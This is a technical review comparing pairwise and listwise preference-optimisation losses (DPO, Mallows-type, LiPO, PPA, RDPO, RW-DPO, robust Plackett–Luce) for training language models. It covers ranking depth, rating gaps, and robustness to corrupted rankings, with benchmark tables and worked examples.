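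For a top-k ranking of K responses, the loss compares the first response with the second at a weight of K − 1, the second with the third at K − 2, and so on down to the k-th response, which it compares with each response below it at a weight of 1. At depth 2, the bread ranking gives A against B a weight of 3, and B against C and B against D a weight of 1 each. When training starts, each comparison pushes with a quarter of its weight, so B gets −3/4 from its loss to A and +2/4 from its two wins, for a net push of −1/4, the same as C and D. The weights cancel in this way at every depth, so even with the full ranking, the first training step pushes A up by 3/4 and each of the others down by 1/4. Depth affects training only after the implicit rewards diverge.

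### Most of the gain came from the loss

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. GPT-4.1-mini judged all the comparisons, so the win rates are not comparable with those from studies that used other judges. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult technical prompts. The UltraFeedback column gives win rates against the preferred responses to 1,961 held-out prompts. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and no reference model.

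| Loss and training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 42.5% |
| DPO, best versus worst | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 62.4% |
| SimPO, best versus worst | 44.2% | 38.8% | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top 2 | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% | 52.0% |
| Logit, best choice | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
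| Logit, top 2 | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 64.0% |
| Mallows, best versus worst | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% | 66.3% |
| Mallows, best choice | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% | 67.6% |
| Mallows, top 2 | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% | 68.9% |

Tang and Feng emphasise the last row, which has the highest score in three of the four columns, but much of its advantage over DPO comes from the change of loss rather than the ranking. With the same best-versus-worst pairs, switching from DPO to the Mallows-type loss added 8.5 points to the raw AlpacaEval win rate, 3.9 on Arena-Hard and 3.9 on UltraFeedback. Using the top two places instead of the pair added a further 4.3, 0.7 and 2.6 points respectively. With the logit loss, using the second place brought no clear benefit, and three of the four scores fell slightly.

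Longer answers probably account for part of the gain too. DPO's raw and length-controlled scores are nearly equal, but the raw scores of the logit and Mallows-type models are 7 to 12 points higher than their length-controlled ones. SimPO, which used a single pair per prompt, had the best length-controlled score.

The other checks gave mixed results. When GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard instead, DPO scored 25.9% and the Mallows-type loss with the top two places (top-2) scored 25.8%. The same loss with only the best and worst responses scored highest, at 27.4%. For Gemma 2 9B, top-2 training had a lower length-controlled score than DPO (55.6% against 58.0%) but a higher raw score. For Mistral 7B, top-2 training was well ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval (29.6% against 23.3%, length-controlled) but not on Arena-Hard.

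### Depths one to four

Tang and Feng tested the logit loss only at depths 1 and 2, but the Mallows-type loss at all four depths. The next table gives the Mallows-type results for lists of five and the comparisons the loss makes. The third column is an estimate of how often those comparisons would be in the wrong order, with each comparison weighted as in the loss. The estimate uses the earlier baseline, in which quality and scoring errors are normally distributed with equal variance.

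| Depth | Comparisons (weights other than 1 in brackets) | Expected share in wrong order | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First with each of the others | 17% | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% |
| 2 | First with second (4), second with each of the last three | 29% | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |
| 3 | First with second (4), second with third (3), third with each of the last two | 33% | 41.1% | 52.6% | 37.7% |
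| 4 | First with second (4), second with third (3), third with fourth (2), fourth with fifth | 34% | 39.9% | 51.1% | 37.4% |

Only the length-controlled scores show a clear peak. They drop 2.0 points between depths 2 and 4, which is large relative to their standard errors of about 0.3 points. The raw win rates differ by at most 1.9 points, and each has a standard error of 1.7. Arena-Hard scores peak at depth 3, but all four lie within 1.4 points of one another, and each has a 95% interval of about ±2 points. None of these error estimates accounts for variation between training runs. Training on the full ranking did no worse than training on the best choice alone, so there is no sign that the lower places did harm overall.

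Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to order, which adds noise or burdens annotators. A reward model produced these rankings, so annotator fatigue can't explain the results. The model's scores could be less reliable for poor responses, but the experiment didn't measure this.

Even if scoring errors are the same size throughout the ranking, greater depth leads to more wrong comparisons. At depth 1, the loss compares the best response with both distant and close ones. At depth 4, it compares only adjacent responses in the ranking, which are the easiest to confuse. But most of the increase in wrong comparisons comes between depths 1 and 2, where all three scores improved. Equal scoring errors therefore don't explain the improvement or much of the later decline. The decline may be specific to this loss, or partly due to chance.

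### Why did all pairs do so badly?

With five responses, a top-2 ranking implies seven pairs: the first against the other four, and the second against the last three. DPO on these pairs had a length-controlled score of 33.0%, compared with 41.2% for DPO on only the best and worst responses. The logit loss used the same orderings and reached 40.1%, so the information about second place can't explain DPO's lower score.

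Statistical theory doesn't predict such a large loss either. Each of the top two responses appears in a pair with every response below it, which satisfies the rule for recovering the true utilities under the Plackett–Luce model. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of reward learning from rankings, reports that Lee, Yi and Oh found that a method based on pairs performed better in practice than the Plackett–Luce likelihood on the same rankings and needed less computation.

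A more likely cause is the amount of training. Using seven pairs per prompt instead of one made the dataset seven times as large and increased training time from 1.5 hours to 11.5. The first and second responses each appeared in four pairs, and this kind of repetition made OpenAI's first reward model for InstructGPT overfit. Training with the logit loss processed each response once per pass and took 3.5 hours. A fair test would give both methods the same number of updates or adjust the learning rate for each.

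### Pairs and rankings with equal training steps

Haldar and colleagues (October 2026) compared listwise methods with pairwise DPO by training base models, which had no previous training in following instructions, for one pass over 1,675 lists of five responses. Each listwise update used 16 lists, and each DPO update used 160 pairs, the number that 16 lists of five contain. All the methods therefore took about 105 steps.

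They then tested whether the trained models gave higher probability to better responses. For each of 369 new prompts, they ranked five existing responses by average log-probability per token and compared this order with the reward model's. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for opposite ones. The last column shows the best of Haldar and colleagues' own objectives, whose optimum preserves the true order in theory.

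| Model | Before training | DPO on pairs | Listwise DPO | Best of their own objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.165 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | −0.043 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.154 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.439 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.486 |

Listwise DPO scored slightly higher than pairwise DPO for all three models. Swapping two neighbours in a list of five changes the correlation by 0.1, so the largest advantage, 0.013, amounts to one fewer swap in about seven lists, and an advantage of 0.005 to one fewer in 20. Over five training runs, the differences for the smallest and largest models were about six times their standard errors, while the difference for the middle model was smaller than its standard error. These standard errors don't include the uncertainty from testing on only 369 prompts.

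The small advantage of full rankings over pairs fits the theory of rankings, since splitting a short list into pairs loses little information. It also supports the view that too much training hurt Tang and Feng's all-pairs model. As in their experiments, changing the loss had a larger effect than moving from pairs to a full ranking.

### Do clear gaps explain the disagreement?

Haldar and colleagues also found that listwise DPO and one of their own objectives improved as ranking depth increased, whereas Tang and Feng found the best results at depth 2 or 3. However, the two studies use "depth" differently. Haldar and colleagues increased depth by adding responses to the list, while Tang and Feng kept the same five responses and ordered more of them.

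Tang and Feng tested list length by training with the Mallows-type loss on the best choice from two, three or five responses. The raw AlpacaEval win rate rose from 48.7% with two responses to 50.5% with three and 51.2% with five. The length-controlled rates were 39.3%, 40.3% and 39.2%, and Arena-Hard scores hardly changed. Longer lists therefore improved the model's writing modestly at best.

Haldar and colleagues' filter for clear gaps between neighbouring responses could still matter, since Tang and Feng don't describe one. Both used the same reward model, but Haldar and colleagues took responses from several language models, while Tang and Feng used only one. Responses from a single model probably have more similar scores, so more of the lower ranks would be near-ties. Removing lists with near-ties might make a full ranking more useful.

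But the filter removes near-ties at the top of the list as well as the bottom, and the required gap of half a point is small compared with the usual spread of scores. Haldar and colleagues didn't report how depth affects training without the filter. To isolate the filter's effect, researchers would need to train at each depth on filtered and unfiltered lists, with the same number of prompts and the same loss. Until then, the different meanings of depth and the different outcomes measured are enough to explain the apparent disagreement.

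### Ordering, choosing and writing

A model's ranking can correlate with the true order even if the model rarely picks the best response. In Haldar and colleagues' lists, the weakest language model's response had an average rank of 4.64 out of 5 before filtering. A rule that always put this response last and ordered the other four at random would have a correlation of about 0.41 with the true order but pick the best response only about 25% of the time. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.44 and the best response picked 29.3% of the time.

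Ranking the whole list more accurately doesn't always help find the best response either. For this model, the objective based on total variation (a measure of how far two distributions differ) gave the best correlation, 0.486, but found the best response in only 28.4% of lists. Listwise DPO had a lower correlation, 0.453, but found it in 30.5%. With 369 test prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so this reversal could be due to chance.

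Writing is a separate outcome again. Haldar and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare each trained model's answers with those of the same model before training:

| Objective | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise DPO | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |
| Tang and Feng's Mallows-type loss | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
| Reverse KL (their own) | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
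| Total variation (their own) | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |

Qwen 1.5B recovered the order better when trained with the reverse-KL objective than with total variation (0.154 against 0.129) and identified the best response slightly more often, but its answers won less often. All of these methods trained on rankings, and the table gives no win rate for pairwise DPO, so it can't show whether rankings lead to better writing than pairs do.

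The opponents were also weak. When asked which dog breed is smallest, the untrained Qwen model replied with an unrelated question, and the version trained with listwise DPO repeated the prompt, then output one non-English token over and over until it reached the length limit. Haldar and colleagues used this example to illustrate the advantage of their own objectives, but it also shows that part of a win rate against a base model comes from learning to answer at all. Tang and Feng started from models that already followed instructions, so further gains required better answers.

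### Top places in recommendation and search

Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *K-order Ranking Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, argue for ordering only the top places because users care mainly about the first few results and give little precise feedback on the rest. They use the same top-k logit loss as Tang and Feng. Their models rank films, books and products. Each model receives a query and 20 candidates and is judged only on how well it ranks them.

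They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and varied how many places in the ranking were ordered. The table shows the results for MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. NDCG@10 ranges from 0 to 1. It is higher when the correct film is nearer the top, and it is 0 when the film is outside the first ten. The adaptive version orders more places when the model rates more candidates as relevant.

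| Places ordered | Correct film ranked first | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.7% | 0.737 |
| 3 | 55.8% | 0.757 |
| 5 | 54.7% | 0.753 |
| 7 | 54.7% | 0.747 |
| 10 | 54.7% | 0.746 |
| Adaptive | 55.8% | 0.762 |

As in Tang and Feng's results, performance peaks at a moderate depth, but the evidence is weak. All the percentages are multiples of 1/95, which implies 95 test cases. Ordering three places therefore put the correct film first for two more users than ordering one, and for one more than ordering ten. The adaptive version also scored higher than full-ranking training on books (50.4% against 48.6%) and on product search (an NDCG@10 of 0.763 against 0.753).

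Cai and colleagues also removed the lower items from training, instead of keeping them as unordered losers. NDCG@10 then fell from 0.762 to 0.749 for films, and by about 0.01 for books and products. If this difference is real, the lower items are useful as examples of what not to put first, even when their order isn't useful.

The proof that top-k training has a better optimum than best-choice training assumes that a model trained only on best choices learns nothing about the order of the other items. This is true if the same item always wins. But if the winner varies as the Plackett–Luce model predicts, all the utilities can eventually be estimated from best choices alone, though unpopular items require more data.

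The argument about imprecise feedback applies only partly to open-ended responses. In the film and book tests, one candidate was the item the user chose next and the other 19 were random, so the user's choice gives no direct evidence about how those 19 compare. But a reward model scores every response to a prompt, and annotators who rank four answers have read all of them. The product search test is closer to open-ended responses because its dataset grades products on a four-level relevance scale.

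Language models are also trained for a different purpose than search engines. It does little harm if a search engine misorders two irrelevant products on a page nobody opens. A language model writes its own answer, and may produce something like C, the half-right explanation of stale bread, far more often than something like D, the crouton recipe. The order of C and D can then affect what users read, even though neither is near the top of the list.

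## Experiments with weighted comparisons and corrupted rankings

A developer who doubts part of a ranking can give it less weight instead of dropping it. Economists do something similar when they estimate a separate scale for each rank, and Tang and Feng's Mallows-type loss gives each position a fixed weight. Other methods weight a comparison by where the model currently ranks the two responses, the gap between their ratings, or an estimate of whether the label is right.

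To see how these rules differ, suppose a judge scores the bread answers A, B, C and D at 9, 7, 4 and 3 out of 10. Partway through training, the model's implicit rewards for them are 0.5, 2.0, 0.3 and −1.5. The model now ranks the crouton recipe last, but it still ranks the long-winded B above the concise A. DPO on all six pairs would put 48% of its total gradient weight on A≻B, the only pair in the wrong order.

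### Position in the ranking

Search engines have long used ranking losses that favour the top of the list. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, applied one of these to language models. It multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by a "lambda weight":

weight = |G(chosen) − G(rejected)| × |1/log₂(1 + t(chosen)) − 1/log₂(1 + t(rejected))|

Here G is 2^ψ − 1, where ψ is the response's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is the response's rank by the model's own implicit rewards. The weight equals the change in discounted cumulative gain (DCG) if the two responses swapped places. DCG is a standard measure of search quality that sums G / log₂(1 + t) over the responses.

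In the example, the model's order is B, A, C, D. The weight is 0.22 for B against D, 0.09 for A against B, and only 0.006 for C against D, which have similar scores and are near the bottom. If the model moved D to first place, the weight on C against D would rise about eightfold. The rule therefore reduces the weight of mistakes about weak responses only while the model ranks those responses low.

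Liu and colleagues trained a model with 770 million parameters to write summaries and continue dialogues. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a larger reward model compared them all with one another. A language model judged the trained model's answers against reference answers from the dataset, and human raters picked the best of three answers, each from a model trained with a different loss.

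| Loss | Judge's win rate, summaries | Judge's win rate, dialogue | Raters' favourite, summaries | Raters' favourite, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weights | 67.1% | 44.8% | 19% | 20% |
| Plackett–Luce, full ranking | 67.1% | 43.3% | 16% | 20% |
| All pairs, lambda weights | 68.3% | 47.9% | 40% | 27% |

The judge's win rates have 95% intervals of about ±1 point, so the lambda weights clearly helped with dialogue but perhaps not with summaries. The raters' average quality scores for summaries were also close, at 3.80 out of 5 for the lambda weights and 3.63 for equal weights. With an 11-billion-parameter model, the lambda weights led equal weights by 1.4 points for summaries and 1.0 for dialogue. In a smaller test that used human rankings of three responses and no reward model, the lambda weights won 27.1% of comparisons and equal weights won 25.5%, a difference of two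 or three prompts out of 155.

The lambda weights depend on both scores and positions, and holding either factor constant gave worse results. The experiment therefore doesn't show that favouring the top of the ranking is enough by itself.

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, trained directly on normalised DCG, or NDCG, which divides DCG by its highest possible value:

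NDCG = [sum of G / log₂(1 + t)] / [the same sum with the responses in the correct order]

For the bread answers, swapping A and B lowers NDCG from 1 to 0.94, swapping C and D lowers it only to 0.996, and moving D to first place lowers it to 0.81. Like the count behind Tang and Feng's loss, NDCG changes only in jumps. The method, called PPA, therefore replaces the sorted list with a table of the probabilities that each response occupies each place. These probabilities change smoothly with the implicit rewards.

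Zhao and colleagues trained on lists of eight responses that a reward model had scored. With Llama 3.1 8B, PPA won 61.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the model before preference training, compared with 60.4% for lambda weights and 59.6% for equal weights. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points if the test used the benchmark's usual 805 questions. People preferred PPA's answers to DPO's in 55% of roughly 100 comparisons, which is compatible with no difference.

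In their ablations with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, a separate preference model favoured PPA's answers over the original model's in 64.3% of cases when the objective covered all eight places, and in 61.9% when it covered only the top four. Discounting lower places more steeply, by 1/t² instead of 1/log₂(1 + t), reduced the figure to 62.5%. Neither result suggests that using the lower places harmed the model. Approximating NDCG more closely tended to make the model worse, so part of PPA's advantage may come from the smoothing.

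### The gap between ratings

A rating gap says how much better one response is, which a ranking leaves out. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add it to the DPO loss in a method called RDPO:

RDPO loss = −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) − (β/β₁) × [s(chosen) − s(rejected)])

Here s is the rating and β₁ controls how much it influences training, with smaller values giving it more influence. With β and β₁ both at 0.1, the values used for the main experiments, each rating point raises the target for the implicit reward difference by 1. If annotators prefer A to D at odds of 6 to 1, DPO's target is 1.8 and RDPO's is 7.8. In the example, the model's implicit reward difference between A and D is already 2, so DPO gives that pair a weight of 0.12, while RDPO gives it 0.98.

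If the ratings of A and C were swapped but the label remained A≻C, the weight on that pair would drop from 0.99 to less than 0.01. The correct comparison would then have almost no effect on training, but it would not be reversed, because the label still determines which response training favors.

Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in 10% or 30% of the training pairs for Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate hardly changed with β₁ = 1/10 but fell quickly with β₁ = 1/40, which makes each rating point count four times as much. Adding random noise to the ratings gave a similar result. In both tests the preference labels stayed correct. But when a ranking comes from a judge's scores, swapping the scores also swaps the label, so these results don't show how RDPO handles wrong rankings.

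They also prove that, with a suitable β₁, RDPO has a guarantee of the same order as DPO's even if the ratings are poor, and a better one if the ratings are accurate. The suitable value depends on the size of the rating errors, which developers seldom know. The best β₁ also varied with the model, from 0.1 for one with 7 billion parameters to 0.005 for one with 1.7 billion.

With accurate ratings, RDPO had the highest win rate in three of six tests, which covered three models and two benchmarks. Some of its lead may come from settings that suited DPO badly. When the researchers tuned β₁ on Zephyr 7B, RDPO's AlpacaEval win rate was 23.4% at β₁ = 0.1 but 11.7% at β₁ = 1, where RDPO is close to DPO. The model scored 15.1% before training.

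ML-RDPO, a second method from the same paper, keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty on the squared difference between the implicit reward gap and the rating gap. It can use pairs without ratings, and it still beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

### Estimated reliability

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate a separate reliability w for every comparison. If d is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the probability of the observed label is

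w × σ(d) + (1 − w) × σ(−d)

Setting w = 1 gives ordinary DPO. At w = 1/2 the label carries no information, and at w = 0 training treats it as reversed.

The method, RW-DPO, first trains a model with DPO. It then divides each d by a robust estimate of the standard deviation of d across the dataset, which gives z. If z is above −c, the comparison keeps its full weight. Below that cut-off, the first update simplifies to

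w = (1 − exp(−c)) / (1 − exp(−|z|))

Training continues with these weights, and the method updates them after each pass. A penalty on low values of w keeps w at exactly 1 for most comparisons. Under some settings w can fall to 0. In the language-model experiment, where c was 0.85, it always stayed above 1/2, so suspicious labels lost influence without being reversed.

Suppose the standard deviation in the bread example is 1. The model ranks B above A, so the label A≻B has z = −1.5. Its weight w falls to 0.74 and the push on that pair drops to a quarter of DPO's, even though the label is correct and the model hasn't learned it. If an annotator had mistakenly put the crouton recipe first, the false label D≻A would have z = −2 and a weight of 0.66, so the method would treat it almost the same as the correct label.

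The table shows how each rule divides its total push among the six correct comparisons.

| Comparison | DPO, equal weights | LiPO | RDPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A≻B | 48% | 48% | 21% | 18% |
| A≻C | 26% | 21% | 21% | 41% |
| A≻D | 7% | 10% | 21% | 11% |
| B≻C | 9% | 16% | 17% | 14% |
| B≻D | 2% | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| C≻D | 8% | 1% | 7% | 13% |

No rule can avoid this confusion entirely when each comparison has one label. Luo and colleagues prove that if correct and reversed labels are equally likely beforehand, even someone who knew the true utilities would misjudge a label with probability 1/(1 + exp|d|), where d is now the true difference in utility. This probability is 1/7 for A against D and 1/3 for C against D. Finding every reversed label among n comparisons requires utility differences of about log n. For the 19,852 comparisons in their experiment, this means odds of about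 20,000 to 1 on every pair.

In that experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained after up to 30% of the labels had been reversed at random. A reward model compared this model's answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% means the two models were equally good.

| Method | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
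| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO matched PLC-DPO, a rival method that mixes each label's loss with the loss for the opposite label, even though it reduced the weight of only 30 to 31% of the reversed labels. It also reduced the weight of 11 to 13% of the unaltered ones. When 10% of the labels were reversed, about three quarters of the comparisons whose weight it reduced had their original label. Some of those original labels may also have been wrong, which could help explain why RW-DPO beat DPO even without added errors.

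RW-DPO is most likely to discount correct comparisons early in training, when the model has learned little. After one pass over the data, 17% to 42% of the discounted labels had in fact been reversed, depending on the error rate, and after two passes 24% to 50% had. More training doesn't remove the risk, since Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that DPO seldom corrects pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. Qi and colleagues select pairs that another trained model gets wrong, because they expect the new model to learn most from them, but RW-DPO would discount many of these pairs.

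Random reversals are also easier to handle than consistent errors. In simulations, RW-DPO reduced the error in the estimated preferences by about two fifths compared with DPO when reversals were random, and by about a fifth when they depended on an irrelevant feature.

### Allowing for a wrong ranking

Wu and colleagues don't try to identify the wrong labels. Their robust loss assumes that any ranking could be wrong with probability up to ρ, and it prepares for the most damaging alternative:

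Robust loss = (1 − ρ) × Plackett–Luce loss for the observed ranking + ρ × Plackett–Luce loss for the worst ranking

Four responses have 24 possible rankings and ten have more than 3.6 million, but finding the worst one takes a single sort. The Plackett–Luce loss for a ranking y₁ ≻ … ≻ yK is

−[r̂(y₁) + … + r̂(yK)] + the sum, over stages k, of log[exp r̂(yₖ) + … + exp r̂(yK)]

The first part is the same for every order. The second part is largest when the responses with high implicit rewards remain among the candidates as long as possible, so the worst ranking reverses the model's own order, removing responses from lowest implicit reward to highest.

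If the implicit rewards equalled the utilities from the earlier examples, the observed ranking A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D would have a probability of 1/6 and a loss of 1.79. The reversed ranking would have a probability of 1/12 × 2/11 × 3/9, or about 0.005, and a loss of 5.29. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss would be 0.95 × 1.79 + 0.05 × 5.29, or about 1.97.

As the model grows more confident, the loss for the reversed ranking rises, which limits how far apart training drives the rewards. This limit affects the top response most. At the same implicit rewards and with ρ = 0.1, the upward push on A falls from 0.50 to 0.28, while the downward push on D falls only from 0.58 to 0.43. This should help most when a response is wrongly ranked first. But ρ is the same for every list, so correct rankings lose some influence too.

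### Corrupted rankings

To test the loss, Wu and colleagues corrupted the training rankings of four UltraFeedback responses in two ways. One swapped the two neighbours with the closest scores, and the other promoted a lower-ranked response to first place. They then compared the trained model's order with correct rankings of new responses, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

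| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in 40% of lists | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Lower response promoted in 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Lower response promoted in every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

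Swapping the closest neighbours in every list lowered the Plackett–Luce model's correlation from 0.362 to 0.322, so it still ordered 66% of pairs correctly, down from 68%. Promoting a lower response in every list reduced the correlation to 0.103, with 55% of pairs ordered correctly. The robust loss with ρ = 0.05 raised that correlation to 0.146, recovering about a sixth of the drop. With ρ = 0.10, the robust loss did worse than the plain one in every row.

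Most of the differences are small enough to be chance. The paper gives two scores, 0.284 and 0.261, for the smaller Qwen3 model with correct rankings and ρ = 0.10, so two runs with the same settings can apparently differ by about 0.02. DPO on Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with 40% of lists corrupted by neighbour swaps (0.365) than with none corrupted (0.333). Still, the direction was consistent across four models, with the robust loss at ρ = 0.05 beating the plain loss in all 14 corrupted settings and losing to it in all four with correct rankings.

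Larger values of ρ substantially lower the correlation. For the smaller Qwen3 model, with neighbouring items swapped in 40% of lists, it fell from 0.274 at ρ = 0.05 to 0.226 at ρ = 0.3 and 0.103 at ρ = 0.5.

The two corruptions also differ in how many false comparisons they create, so these results alone don't show that errors at the top are far worse than errors elsewhere. A neighbour swap reverses one of the six pairs. Promoting the second, third or fourth response to the top reverses one, two or three pairs. If each promotion is equally likely, the average is two reversed pairs, and the corrupted rankings have an average correlation of 0.33 with the correct ones. The trained model kept 28% of its original correlation, which is roughly in line with that figure. Neighbour swaps also involve the most similar responses, so they should do less harm wherever they occur.

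Neither test isolates errors at the bottom of the ranking. The closest neighbours may be first and second, second and third, or third and fourth, and a promotion always changes the first place. A direct test would swap only the top two responses in one dataset and only the bottom two in another, using lists where both pairs have similar score gaps so that each swap reverses one comparison of about the same difficulty. The gradient weights at the start of training suggest that the bottom swap would do more harm under the Plackett–Luce loss, but none of these experiments tested this.

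The total harm from an error also depends on how often it happens. Promoting a response in 40% of lists lowered the correlation to 0.321, about the same as swapping the closest neighbours in every list. Under the Plackett–Luce model with the bread utilities, annotators would put the crouton recipe first in only 8% of rankings, but they would put it ahead of the half-right explanation in 33%. A severe mistake at the top may therefore do less damage overall than a mild one that annotators make four times as often.

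### Lists of two and four during training

The errors in those tests were artificial. Wu and colleagues also ran an online test, in which the model being trained wrote new responses and a fixed reward model ranked them. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won.

| Responses per list | ρ | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
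|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 7.8% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 10.2% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 7.1% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 5.9% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 9.4% | 28.9% |

Without the robust term, both models did slightly worse with lists of four than with lists of two, although the longer lists contain more information. With the best value of ρ, lists of four did better than plain lists of two, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the term makes longer lists more reliable. At its best setting, the term added about 5 points to lists of four and about 2.5 to lists of two, which left the two lengths almost level. Judging from the percentages, the test set had about 256 prompts, so the best result with four responses beat the best with two by about one prompt for the smaller model and three for the larger. The best ρ also differed between the models, and the larger one gained almost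 nothing with ρ = 0.02. Most of the improvement over plain lists of two therefore seems to come from the way the robust term limits confidence, which works even when a list contains only one comparison.
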